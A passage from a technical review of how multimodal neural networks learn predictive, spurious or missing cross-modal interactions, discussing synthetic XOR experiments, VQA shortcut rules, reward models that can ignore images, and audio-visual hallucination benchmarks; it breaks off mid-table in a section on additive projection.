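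In this theory, a rule is simple if it needs few units, and such a rule is not always low-order. If words and face are each coded as +1 or −1, the square of their sum is 4 when they match and 0 when they do not, so one squaring unit can detect sarcasm. Abbe and colleagues similarly found that single inputs lose their advantage over pairs when the activation squares its input. A fusion layer that multiplies text features by image features may therefore learn cross-modal products, whether predictive or spurious, as easily as it learns single features, though neither theory has been worked out for such a layer.

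## Experiments in which the true interaction is known

With natural data, researchers rarely know which interactions are real. Suppose a classifier treats "great" in front of a brick wall as a sign of sarcasm, then misclassifies several new clips with that combination. The link to sarcasm may have been a coincidence, but the new clips could also have wrong labels or come from unusual scenes. With artificial data, researchers write the rule that produces the labels, so they know that any interaction outside it is spurious. They can also generate as many new examples as they need to check.

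Artificial data also make it possible to measure an interaction exactly, because its size depends on how often each combination of inputs occurs, which is known. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *On Dropout, Overfitting, and Interaction Effects in Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of their dropout paper, define a pure interaction effect as variation in the output that a group of variables explains but no smaller set within the group can. The earlier "happy" rule gives 1 for positive words with a smile and 0 for everything else. If all four combinations are equally common, the variance of the output is 3/16, of which the words alone account for 1/16, the face alone for 1/16 and the interaction for 1/16. If positive words always came with a smile and negative words with a frown, the words alone would always give the right answer, so the interaction effect would be zero even though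 the rule is the same.

### Networks trained on pure noise

Lengerich and colleagues generated 1,500 examples with 25 inputs each, all random numbers between −1 and 1. The target was another random number, unrelated to the inputs, so any effect a network learned came from chance patterns in the sample. The networks had three hidden layers of either 32 or 128 units, giving them about 3,000 or 36,000 weights.

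To find out what a trained network had learned, the researchers used distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate it. Their simpler models were sums of decision trees, built in stages:

1. The first trees ask one question each, such as whether input 7 is above 0.3. A sum of such trees is additive, so it captures the effects of single inputs.
2. Trees that ask up to two questions in a row then imitate whatever part of the network's output the first trees missed. They capture the effects of pairs.
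3. Trees with three questions do the same for triples. The researchers group all higher orders together.

The size of an effect is the variance of its contribution to the output. Each stage fits only what the previous stages left unexplained, so a pair's effect excludes anything that single inputs can explain. The accuracy of the measurement is limited by how closely the trees imitate the network.

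Without dropout, the networks fitted the noise with high-order interactions as well as effects of single inputs, although every true effect was zero. Dropout shrank the high-order effects most. Lengerich and colleagues give the sizes of the first-, second- and third-order effects only in charts, but ordinary regression gives a sense of scale. Even when the target is unrelated to the inputs, a regression explains some of the target's variance in the training data. On average, that fraction equals the number of terms divided by one less than the number of examples.

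| Terms in the regression | Number of terms | Variance explained in training, 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | 25 | 1.7% |
| Single inputs and pairwise products | 325 | 22% |
| The same and products of three inputs | 2,625 | 100% |

With products of three inputs, the regression has more terms than examples and can reproduce every random target exactly, but it would have no predictive power on new examples. A neural network does not treat all terms equally, so its effects need not follow these proportions, but it can make the same accidental fits.

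Networks easily fit chance interactions in noise, even though they are notoriously slow to learn XOR and its extensions to more inputs. Lengerich and colleagues argue that learning some interaction is different from learning the right one. As the number of candidates grows, a network becomes more likely to fit one of them by accident and less likely to learn the real one.

The experiment shows that networks learn interactions from noise. It did not divide the inputs into modalities or test any particular kind of fusion, but some of these interactions would be cross-modal if the inputs came from text and images.

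### A rare interaction among easier cues

Other experiments put a real interaction into the data and check whether a network finds it. The artificial data of Kontras and colleagues, in which only a few examples required both modalities, had 32 numbers per modality and a label that was 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each example revealed its label in one of three ways:

- In 45 percent of the examples, six numbers in the first modality indicated the label, so that modality was enough.
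- In another 45 percent, six numbers in each modality indicated it, so either modality was enough.
- In the remaining 10 percent, each modality encoded one hidden bit, and the label was 1 if the two bits differed. As in the sarcasm table, neither bit was any use alone.

All the other numbers were noise. The training set had 1,800 examples, so about 180 of them required both modalities. The network combined the outputs of two encoders, one for each modality, and had about 2.4 million weights in total.

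Ordinary fusion reached 94.4 percent accuracy overall but 50.1 percent on examples that required both modalities. A network that had learned no useful interaction would score about the same, because answering the easier 90 percent perfectly and guessing on the rest would give 95 percent.

The loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, fell to zero on the training examples that required both modalities but rose on validation examples of the same kind. Validation loss can rise while accuracy stays at 50 percent, because the loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A model that gives both labels a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 per example. If it becomes 99 percent confident in every answer and is still right only half the time, its average loss rises to about 2.3.

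The network had therefore memorised these training examples. It could have learned the true rule, because it answered 89 percent of new examples of this kind correctly when the researchers added a penalty for staying confident while parts of a modality were masked.

However, the network may not have memorised the labels through a cross-modal interaction. Every example contains its own random numbers in each modality, so a network of this size could recognise the 180 training examples from one modality alone. In the XOR-cluster theorem, the rule that memorised the training labels was additive. Ordinary fusion missed the true interaction here, but we would need a decomposition like the one Lengerich and colleagues used on noise to find out whether it learned false ones instead.

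### What the gradients rule out

A common explanation for such failures is that the easier examples interfere with learning the interaction. Each training step combines the weight changes that would reduce the model's errors on different examples. If the changes for the easier examples were opposite to those needed to learn the interaction, they would cancel out. The model might also fail to learn the interaction if the examples that require it produced hardly any change in the weights. Kontras and colleagues used two measures to test both possibilities throughout training.

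Write s_g for the list of the model's current errors on a group of examples g, and v_g for the change in the weights that those errors call for. The strength of the group's learning signal is

λ_g = ‖v_g‖² / ‖s_g‖²

High strength means that small errors lead to large changes in the weights. The examples that required both modalities had the highest strength of the three groups, so their errors were strong enough to affect the weights.

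The alignment between groups g and h is the cosine of the angle between their changes:

cos(g, h) = (v_g · v_h) / (‖v_g‖ ‖v_h‖)

Suppose a network has two weights. If one group would change them by (3, 0) and another by (0, 2), the cosine between the changes is 0 and neither interferes with the other. If the second group would instead change them by (−1, 2), the cosine is about −0.45 and the changes partly cancel. In the experiment, the alignment stayed near zero or slightly positive, which rules out strong cancellation between the groups.

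The easier examples may still have an advantage that the strength measure doesn't capture. Strength is a rate per unit of error, so a group's total influence also depends on how much error it has. Each of the two easier groups has 4.5 times as many examples as the hard one. If all examples start with errors of similar size, each easier group starts with 4.5 times the hard group's total squared error, and at first it will change the weights more than the hard group does unless its strength is less than 1/4.5 of the hard group's.

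Kontras and colleagues mention further limits. The measures describe the network only at a given moment in training, and differences in strength may partly reflect how common each group is. The design also makes an alignment near zero more likely, because each kind of signal has its own block of inputs and each example uses only one kind, so the groups mostly affect different weights in the first layer. In a real clip, a smile may be a cue both by itself and through its mismatch with the words, so the groups could interfere with each other in ways this experiment cannot detect.

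### A misleading cue in one modality

Kontras and colleagues also built a task in which every example contains both the interaction and a shortcut. Each modality has 64 numbers, four of which encode a hidden bit, and the label again depends on whether the two bits differ. Six other numbers in the first modality are correlated with the label in the training set but not in the test set. The training set has 300 examples and the test set has 30,000.

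The researchers varied the strength of the correlation. Once it reached 0.6, the test accuracy of ordinary fusion fell to chance. All six numbers share this correlation, so a rule that averages them would give the right training label about 97 percent of the time at 0.6, about 86 percent at 0.4, and about 69 percent at 0.2. The interaction gives the right answer almost every time, yet at 0.6 the network already relied on the slightly less accurate cue. This fits the preference for single inputs over products that Abbe and colleagues found.

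The fault is a unimodal shortcut, because the misleading numbers all belong to one modality. Unlike a spurious cross-modal interaction, it can go unnoticed on held-out data that contains the same cue. At a correlation of 1.0, the network's training accuracy levelled off during the first pass through the data, and its accuracy on validation examples with the cue was close to 100 percent. The problem appeared only when the correlation was removed.

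| Task | Training examples that require both modalities | Accuracy on held-out data from the same source | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interaction | about 180 of 1,800 | 50.1% on examples that require both | the network memorised training examples |
| Misleading cue, correlation 1.0 | none, because the cue is enough | about 100% | the network relied on one modality |

A network can score at chance in the test and still have learned something about the interaction. The test shifts the six numbers in every example to the side that meant label 0 in training, rather than replacing the cue with neutral noise. A network that relies only on the cue will then answer 0 every time and be right half the time, but so will a network that has learned the interaction and gives the cue more weight. Centring the six numbers on zero would distinguish the two cases. Kontras and colleagues conclude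 that fusion was "discarding the cross-modal signal", which is a stronger conclusion than their test supports.

### Overfitting or competition between modalities

Researchers disagree about why multimodal networks fail to learn interactions. One explanation is overfitting, in which the network memorises the examples that require both modalities instead of finding the rule behind them. The other is modality competition, also called greedy learning, in which the network learns the easiest modality first and makes little further use of the rest once it can predict most labels from that modality.

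*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence here for greedy learning. The researchers used networks with one branch per modality, and the branches exchanged information at several layers. To measure how much a branch depended on the other modality, they replaced the incoming information with its average over the training set and recorded the relative loss of accuracy. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63 percent of its accuracy without depth, while the depth branch lost only 1 percent without colour, so the network hardly used the colour video.

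As a control, Wu and colleagues gave networks the same modality twice. Averaged over many training runs, the difference in use between the two copies was about zero. With two different modalities, it was about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for three-dimensional objects seen from the front and back. Differences in how fast the networks learned from each modality followed nearly the same pattern. When the researchers sped up learning from the neglected modality, the imbalance shrank, which supports their view that learning speed is a cause.

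The digit task is similar to the misleading-cue task but uses real handwriting. Each example paired a grey image with a coloured one, and the colour was strongly correlated with the digit in training but only weakly in testing. A network trained only on the grey images reached 99.1 percent accuracy, while ordinary training on both images gave 45.3 percent. In the other tasks, which had no planted cue, the two-modality network did slightly better than the best single-modality network, with 90.1 against 89.3 percent for objects and 79.8 against 77.6 percent for gestures trained from scratch. Uneven use of modalities was common, but it severely reduced accuracy only in the data with a misleading cue.

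The two explanations can call for opposite remedies. A standard remedy for overfitting is a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Wu and colleagues tried one on the object images and found that stronger penalties made the networks use the two views more unevenly.

Greedy learning is also a different problem from a missing interaction. A model can use both modalities equally and still only add their scores. Kontras and colleagues tested four methods that balance the use of modalities, and looked at the examples that every single-modality model got wrong. In humour detection, ordinary fusion answered 19.2 percent of these examples correctly, while the balancing methods answered only 11.0 to 15.9 percent correctly. On hateful memes, where the meaning often depends on text and image together, the balancing methods raised the score from 33.8 percent to between 42.1 and 45.9. If competition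 were the main obstacle in both datasets, balancing should have helped in both. But some of these examples may not need an interaction, because single-modality models can also all fail on an example when its label is wrong.

Kontras and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of what the network learns. In their analysis of the rare-interaction task, they say that it learns the cross-modal cues but quickly overfits them. When they introduce their training method, and again in their conclusion, they say that it fits the easier signals first and never learns the interaction.

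The measurements from the rare-interaction task support a narrower claim, that the network memorised the hard examples, those that required both modalities. Its accuracy on hard validation examples stayed at chance while its training accuracy rose, so the measurements show no sign that it learned the true interaction and later lost it. A small, brief improvement could have gone unnoticed, because only about 20 of the 200 validation examples were hard. The easier examples may still have contributed to the failure by shaping the network before it memorised the hard ones. Training the same network on the 180 hard examples alone would test this. If it still failed, the easier examples could not be the cause.

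The closest evidence comes from runs in which Kontras and colleagues varied the mixture of examples but kept the training set at 1,800. The overall accuracy of ordinary fusion dropped sharply as examples that required both modalities came to dominate. Those mixtures contained few easier examples, and the hard ones were no longer rare, so neither competition from easier examples nor the scarcity of hard ones can be the whole explanation.

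The misleading-cue task supports the explanation that the network learns one modality first. The network learned the cue almost immediately and did well on validation data, which rules out ordinary overfitting as the main problem. The two explanations therefore fit different failures, and both could occur in the same network. A developer can begin to distinguish them by measuring accuracy on held-out examples that require both modalities. Memorisation will lower that accuracy, but a shortcut will go undetected as long as those examples also contain the misleading cue.

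### From toy tasks to natural data

These experiments show that the failures can happen, but not how often they happen in practice. The data in the pure-noise experiment contain no real pattern to learn. When data contain strong real patterns, training may fit those first and fit fewer accidental ones. The XOR tasks are also extreme because neither half of the interaction carries any information by itself. A sarcastic speaker's tone of voice, by contrast, may itself signal sarcasm, which could help a network find the mismatch or lead it to ignore the face. The XOR networks also started from random weights and trained on at most 1,800 examples, whereas many practical systems start from encoders trained on far larger collections.

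Kontras and colleagues turned acted emotion clips into irony examples, which are closer to natural data. They could set the share of ironic clips, and ordinary fusion seemed to improve as that share grew. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clips that are ironic with the share of ironic clips that the model flags. But a model that calls every clip ironic also gets a higher F1 score as the share of ironic clips grows.

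| Share of ironic clips | F1 of ordinary fusion | F1 of calling every clip ironic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| 8.3% | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| 16.7% | 39.7 | 28.6 |
| 33.3% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The networks also recognised many of the other emotions, so they did not call every clip ironic. But much of the apparent improvement could come from the changing share of ironic clips, so we can't tell from these scores how many examples a network needs to learn the interaction.

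Using real recordings also makes the true interaction less certain than it is with artificial data. The replacement voice in an ironic clip can come from any actor in the same part of the dataset, so it will usually belong to someone other than the person on screen. A network could then detect irony from a man's voice paired with a woman's face, without comparing their emotions. That would be a source-specific interaction, but it would count as a success in the test because the researchers made the training and test clips in the same way.

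## Rules found in a visual question answering dataset, and tests of current models

Even without a list of the true rules in natural data, researchers can search the data for combinations that predict the label and then look for cases where those combinations fail. Dancette and colleagues did this in 2021 for VQA v2, a dataset of about 1.1 million questions on 200,000 photographs.

### Mining questions and pictures for rules

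The researchers first turned every example into a list of words. An object detector labelled the things in the photograph, choosing from 1,600 possible labels, and the researchers combined its labels with the words of the question and the answer. An example about a tennis player might become "what, sport, this, racket, man, tennis". The list left out word order and the positions of the objects.

The questions contain about 13,000 different words, so there are 13,000 × 1,600 = 20.8 million possible pairs of a word and an object. There are about 135 billion combinations of two words and an object. The training set has only about 413,000 examples, so most combinations never occur, and the search looks for those that occur repeatedly:

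1. A data-mining program lists every set of items that appears together in at least about eight training examples.
2. Each set that includes an answer becomes a rule. The words and objects are its condition, and the answer is its prediction. The rule's support is the number of training examples that meet the condition, and its confidence is the share of those examples that have the predicted answer.
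3. The researchers discard rules with a confidence below 30 percent. If one condition predicts several answers, they keep only the most confident rule.
4. They also discard a longer rule when a shorter one predicts the same answer with higher confidence. For example, if questions containing "is there" have the answer "yes" 70 percent of the time, a rule that adds "cat" and is right only 60 percent of the time is superfluous.

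This search produced about 1.12 million rules. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and about one million, or 90 percent, use both. There are more rules than training examples because many rules overlap. For instance, one rule predicts an answer from the words "what" and "animals" and a giraffe in the image, and another uses all of these plus the word "these".

One of the rules predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. In the training set, 667 examples met this condition, and the rule was right for all but 13 of them (98.05 percent). In the validation set, 291 examples met it, and the rule was right for all but three (98.97 percent). In one of those three, the picture contains a racket, but the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the answer is soccer.

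A chance interaction would have failed on the validation set. The tennis rule held there, and the rules also held as a group, with about as many above 90 percent confidence as in training. That comparison doesn't confirm each rule individually, because the validation set is about half the size of the training set, so a rule with eight training examples will have only about four there. A rule that predicts "tennis racket" from "holding", "this", "what" and a racket was right for 75 percent of 26 training examples but for only one of three validation examples.

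The tennis rule is therefore predictive for questions and photographs like those in VQA v2, but it would become spurious in a collection where most rackets were for badminton. Dancette and colleagues treated the rules as shortcuts because they ignore most of a question's meaning. They studied the exceptions within VQA v2 and did not test the rules on another collection.

A rule can also use both modalities without requiring a cross-modal interaction. Suppose an additive model gives "tennis" one point for the words "what sport" and one point for a racket in the picture. "Tennis" wins with two points, because "baseball" gets a point only from the question and "tennis racket" gets one only from the picture. The model needs an interaction when the same object must raise an answer's score for one question and lower it for another. A picture of a dog makes the answer to "Is there a dog?" yes and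 the answer to "Is there a cat?" no, and a picture of a cat reverses both answers, which is the same pattern as in the sarcasm table. The one million multimodal rules are therefore predictive combinations, and an unknown share of them require an interaction.

### Questions on which every rule fails

Dancette and colleagues used the rules to divide the 214,354 validation examples into three groups. In 63,298 of them, the counterexamples, at least one rule applied but every rule that applied gave the wrong answer. The researchers named the test built from these VQA-CounterExamples. In 147,681 "easy" examples, at least one rule gave the right answer. No rule applied to the remaining 3,375.

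They then tested several existing models on these groups. UpDown uses attention to select among detected objects, and BLOCK combines objects and question by multiplying their features. ViLBERT is a Transformer first trained on a separate collection of captioned pictures. For comparison, the researchers also combined 115,718 of the rules into a classifier that takes a weighted vote, in which rules with higher confidence count more.

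| Model | All examples | Counterexamples | Easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42.26% | 0.00% | 61.13% |
| Question only | 44.12% | 11.59% | 58.61% |
| Image only | 23.70% | 1.58% | 33.58% |
| UpDown | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 32.91% | 77.65% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 39.24% | 80.50% |

UpDown and ViLBERT lost almost 30 points on the counterexamples. BLOCK did slightly better than UpDown overall but a point worse on the counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues suggest that BLOCK's fusion captures shortcuts better. With so many questions, a one-point difference is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions, but it could come from variation between training runs.

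The researchers also tried seven existing remedies for shortcuts, most aimed at question-only shortcuts. Most of their developers had used VQA-CP, which rearranges the same data so that the usual answer to a type of question differs between training and testing. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each remedy is added to UpDown.

| Remedy | VQA-CP | Counterexamples | All VQA v2 validation examples |
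|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.49 | −1.66 | −1.64 |
| LMH + RMFE | +14.81 | −0.77 | −2.56 |
| ESR | +8.76 | −0.65 | −0.56 |
| LMH | +12.31 | +0.35 | −2.37 |
| LfF | −0.25 | +0.36 | +0.05 |
| LMH + CSS | +19.21 | +0.45 | −9.97 |
| RandImg | +15.63 | +0.50 | −0.18 |

No remedy gained more than half a point on the counterexamples, and the one with the largest gain on VQA-CP lost almost ten points on VQA v2 overall. Dancette and colleagues point out that most of these methods rely on knowledge of how the answers in VQA-CP change between training and testing. A method that learns to avoid the usual training answer will do well on VQA-CP, but avoiding that answer doesn't help when it is usually right.

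### Hard questions or misleading rules

The low scores on the counterexamples do not by themselves show that the models use the rules. Yes-or-no questions mostly ended up among the easy examples. Questions beginning with "what", "where" or "why", which have many more possible answers, mostly ended up among the counterexamples. Suppose a model uses none of the rules and answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and 50 percent of other questions correctly. If yes-or-no questions make up half of the easy examples and a tenth of the counterexamples, the model will score 65 percent on the easy examples and 53 percent on the counterexamples.

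Selecting examples where every rule fails also concentrates mistakes in the data. If an annotator typed the wrong answer, the sensible rules will all disagree with it, and the example becomes a counterexample that no good model can get right. Dancette and colleagues checked counterexamples by hand and found that only a minority had wrong or ambiguous answers, but they do not give a figure. They also tested another source of error, the object detector, by replacing its labels with human ones and repeating the search. UpDown scored 37.77 percent on the new counterexamples, and the remedies still improved this by at most 0.41 points.

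ViLBERT's results are also compatible with the counterexamples simply being harder. It beat UpDown by 5.3 points on the counterexamples and by 3.8 on the easy examples, and a generally better model might improve on both.

Comparing individual rules with the models' answers gives more specific evidence. If a question is merely difficult, a model's wrong answers should vary, whereas a model that follows a rule will make the mistake the rule predicts. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "sport" and "this" and the image contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation examples and was wrong for four. UpDown and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" for all 31, including those four. A model given only the question never gave that answer and mostly answered "baseball", so the words alone do not explain why the other two models' answers matched the rule.

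Another rule predicts "surfing" when the question contains the word "doing" and the image contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. The rule was wrong for seven of 55 examples, and again both models answered "surfing" every time. The question-only model did so 23.6 percent of the time.

However, Dancette and colleagues chose these rules from more than a million because they agreed best with the models. If a model had an even chance of repeating a rule's mistake on each exception, it would repeat all four skateboarding mistakes one time in 16 and all seven surfing mistakes one time in 128. Many rules would then agree perfectly with the model by chance. Object detector errors also caused some of the exceptions. In one picture, the detector mistook a scooter for a skateboard. UpDown and ViLBERT also use detected objects, so they could have given the rule's answer because they had the same wrong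 information.

The agreement makes it plausible that the models use some of these rules, but we can't tell from it how much of the 30-point loss is due to them. To find out, a researcher would have to change one part of an example, such as the skateboard in the picture, by removing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

### Reward models that can do without the image

With a unimodal shortcut, researchers can make that kind of change by leaving out a modality. *The Devil Is in the Details* did this for reward models built on InternVL2-8B, an open model that accepts text and images. Each training example had a picture, a question and two answers, and the reward model had to score the better answer higher. The researchers used three datasets and tested each model on held-out data from the one it was trained on and on the other two.

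The models were right 91.4 percent of the time on average on their own datasets, but only 68.1 percent on the others. The model trained on the POVID dataset reached 100 percent on its own held-out data and as little as 47.8 percent elsewhere, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers removed the pictures from both training and testing, accuracy on held-out data from the same source fell by only 1.2 points on average, so the models hardly needed the pictures to succeed there.

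The shortcut in POVID arises because its developers made the worse answers by inserting false details into good ones. These details are often irrelevant to the question, so a model can recognise a worse answer from the text alone, without checking it against the picture. Length is another text-only cue, but the text-only models lost little accuracy when the researchers balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers in the test.

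The researchers also used a text-only copy of each model to split the data from other sources into examples that the copy got right and examples it got wrong. On average, the full model's accuracy was 39.5 points lower on the second group. As with the VQA counterexamples, the second group may be harder for other reasons. The experiment without pictures avoids this problem because it compares results on the same examples.

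As a remedy, they trained the text-only copy alongside the full model and gave each example the weight

L_text / (L_full + L_text)

where L_text and L_full are the two models' losses on that example. Suppose the full model's loss is 0.5. If the text-only loss is 0.1, the text nearly settles the answer and the weight is 0.17. If the text-only loss is 2, the weight is 0.8. This raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent and lowered it on the original ones from 91.4 to 90.2 percent.

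The same weighting could make a model rely more on the tennis rule. The words "what sport" do not determine whether the answer is tennis, so a question-only model will have a high loss on many of the tennis examples. The weighting would increase the influence of these examples, which teach a model to answer "tennis" whenever the image contains a racket. RUBi and LMH also use a question-only model during training, which may partly explain why they helped so little on the VQA counterexamples.

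### Sounds that models infer from pictures

Researchers can rarely search the full training data of a large pretrained model for rules. Instead they estimate from public collections which things usually occur together, or they change the model's input. The newest proprietary model in the tests below is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and many of the scores come from 2024 models.

Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, tested models on 1,200 clips with video, sound or both. For each clip they wrote one question about something present and one about something absent, such as "Did you hear hammering in the audio?" Some of the absent things were ones that often accompany what the clip does contain. To measure how often two things occur together in a collection of captions, they used a co-occurrence score, which for one pair is

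number of captions that mention both / (number that mention the first + number that mention the second)

If 100 captions mention birdsong, 300 mention a tree and 40 mention both, the score is 40/(100 + 300) = 0.1. Two things that always occur together score 0.5. In three open models, false "yes" answers involved higher-scoring pairs than correct "no" answers did.

That result is a correlation. Things that often occur together may also be common or hard to distinguish, and either could lead to false answers even if the model hasn't learned to link them. The high and low scores come from different clips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence.

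The models made many more mistakes about absent sounds than about absent objects. The table shows results for clips that lacked a sound or object but contained something that usually occurs with it.

| Model | Said "no" to an absent object | Said "no" to an absent sound | Said "yes" to a present sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.0% | 49.0% | 83.0% |
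| FAVOR | 85.0% | 53.0% | 95.0% |
| GroundingGPT | 35.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The last column is necessary because a model can fail this test without using co-occurrence. GroundingGPT answered "yes" to almost every question about a sound, whether or not the sound was present. VideoLLaMA2 was very good at rejecting absent sounds but missed more than a quarter of those that were present.

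It is more plausible that the two Gemini models inferred sounds from the picture. In one of Leng and colleagues' clips, a hammer is in view but the only sounds are a voice and birdsong. As they blurred the video, the model they tested became less likely to report hammering. Because the test changed only the picture, it shows that the picture influenced the model's answer in this one clip.

Whether this involves an interaction depends on which inputs we compare. A model that reports the sounds of whatever it sees, and ignores the sound track, has no interaction between picture and sound. But the question is also an input, and the model combines it with the picture:

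| | Hammer in view | Dog in view |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you hear hammering?" | yes | no |
| "Did you hear barking?" | no | yes |

This rule has the same form as the sarcasm table, so it requires an interaction between the question and the picture. It works well in ordinary videos because people usually film a hammer or a dog when it is doing something audible. It fails when the hammer is lying on a bench. The interaction is therefore source-specific, and of the failures in these tests it is the most similar to the barman's "great" in front of a brick wall.

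Later studies used a stronger test, replacing the sound track while keeping the picture. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models describe the picture and sound of 500 clips, half with the original sound and half with sound from another clip. A separate language model compared the descriptions with human captions. For Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, the descriptions of sound were 60 percent accurate on the original clips and 23 percent accurate on the swapped ones.

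The model had processed the new sound, at least in part. Selvakumar and colleagues translated its internal representations of the sound into words, such as "keyboard" and "horse", which captured 61.4 percent of what the human captions described. That percentage measures something slightly different from the accuracy of a description, so 61.4 and 23 can be compared only roughly.

They then blocked parts of the model while it generated descriptions. On swapped clips, its descriptions of the sound improved when its later layers could no longer use the picture. On the original clips, its descriptions of the sound stayed about as good when it could no longer use the sound. It must have been getting the information from the picture, so a good score on ordinary clips is poor evidence that the model uses the sound.

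Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, found a similar dependence in VideoLLaMA2. Giving the model more frames of video lowered its score on questions about sound from 76.8 to 74.0. Adding sound raised its score on questions about the picture from 61.5 to 77.2, so only the picture interfered. On the questions from Leng and colleagues in which the picture suggests an absent sound, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly answered "no" 36.5 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 56.5 percent, and VideoLLaMA2 64.5 percent. Further training of VideoLLaMA2, partly on clips with swapped sound, raised its rate to 82.0 percent. The model could therefore learn to rely less on the picture, although it had not done so from ordinary videos.

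### Cues inside the picture

Several tests that their developers call multimodal concern a cue and an object in the same image. *MM-SPUBENCH* uses images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, had misclassified. GPT-4V listed the misleading features of each image and wrote a question with four possible answers. The 2,400 questions cover nine kinds of cue, including background, colour, relative size and objects that usually occur together.

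GPT-4V answered 80.90 percent of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 77.97 percent, Claude 3 Opus 77.18 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.06 percent. The smaller open models did much worse, and InstructBLIP's 22.59 percent was below the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4V was answering questions it had written, so its lead may not reflect better resistance to misleading cues. GPT-4V did best on objects that usually occur together, with 85.33 percent, and worst on relative size, with 67.60 percent.

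These scores don't measure how much harm the misleading cues did. The test has no matching set of pictures in which the same boot stands in a hallway instead of among toiletries. Many of its images are also sketches or have added noise, so a wrong answer could come from the misleading cue or from an object that is hard to recognise.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) included such a comparison. It took pairs of an object and its usual companion, such as a fire hydrant and a street, and divided photographs into four groups by whether each was present. Llama 3.2 recognised 96 percent of hydrants in street scenes but 83 percent elsewhere. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. Across objects in COCO, a standard photograph collection, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate fell from 88.0 to 67.6 percent without the companion,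 and it reported absent objects 26 times as often when the companion was present.

These gaps are somewhat inflated, because for each object Hosseini and colleagues tried a list of possible companions and reported the one with the largest effect. They compared the effects with a random baseline and found them larger than selection alone would produce. They used unaltered photographs, so a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or more oddly lit than one in a street.

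The street increased "yes" answers both with and without a hydrant. That looks like a main effect, which an additive model can produce. The researchers also found the same kind of bias in the part of the model that processes images alone. The failure is thus a shortcut within the image. The failure in *SAGE* is also a shortcut within the image. The largest CLIP model tested there classified 88.6 percent of land birds and water birds correctly overall, but only 27.6 percent in its worst combination of bird and background.

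*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests something closer to the tennis rule, because the question matters as well. The researchers edited pictures to give birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, and asked five models to count the legs. The models were right 2.12 percent of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was never right. A rule such as answering "two" when the question is "how many legs" and the picture shows a bird would produce this result. An additive model could also follow that rule, by adding points to "two" for the bird and to all small numbers for the question. Thin legs are also hard to see, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how often a model applied the rule and how often it miscounted.

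### Tests that no single input can pass

*SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that requires an interaction between speech and video. It uses cooking videos whose narration describes what is on screen, and a second version of the clips with narration from other videos. The model has to say whether the speech describes the events in the picture. Both versions contain the same kinds of narration and pictures, so neither input alone should reveal the answer.

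| Model | Accuracy | Matched clips it recognised as matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.10% | 96.64% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.70% | 86.04% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 55.10% | 100.00% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 50.00% | 100.00% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score shows that a large pretrained model can detect this kind of mismatch. Qwen3-Omni did worse than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni, because it answered "yes" for every matched clip and for about nine in ten mismatched ones. It could transcribe the speech with few errors, so it had the information it needed.

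A low score here means that a model did not use the right interaction, but it may not have used a wrong one either. For example, VideoLLaMA2 answered "yes" every time, which requires neither the picture nor the sound.

Another part of the test measures whether speech misleads a model about what it sees. Zhang and colleagues combined an action from the narration with an object in the picture, or the reverse, and asked whether the resulting event was visible. On a mix of these questions and questions about real events, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy was 74.34 percent. It rose to 87.08 percent without the sound, so the speech caused many of the model's mistakes. But the model also reached 80.34 percent with the sound and no picture, so many of the questions can be answered without seeing the event and, unlike the matching task, do not require a cross-modal interaction.

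None of these tests measures a spurious interaction directly. For the tennis rule, a direct test would use pictures of a soccer field with and without a racket in the foreground. Each picture would come with two questions about the game played on the field, one containing "what sport" and one worded differently. The right answer is always soccer, so any increase in the model's score for "tennis" comes from the racket, the wording or their combination. The calculation that Ma and Lin used for images and sound can separate the three. It should use the score rather than the model's final answer because, as with the "happy" rule, an additive model may output "tennis" only when both cues are present, which would look like an interaction.

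## Measuring how far a trained model depends on interactions

The soccer-field test would isolate a single rule, and only one that someone already suspects. Other methods change the inputs and record the outputs to estimate how much a trained model depends on all its cross-modal interactions together.

### Removing the interactions from a model's outputs

Hessel and Lee proposed a method called the empirical multimodally-additive projection. It replaces a model's outputs with the closest ones that an additive model could produce:

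1. Run the model on every pairing of a text and an image from the test set, including pairs that never occurred together. A test set of N examples gives N² pairs.
2. Calculate the average output for each text, for each image and for all pairs.
3. For each real example, replace the output with its text average plus its image average minus the overall average.

Suppose the sarcasm classifier gives the following scores, where a score above zero means "sarcastic":

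| | Smiling face | Frowning face | Average |
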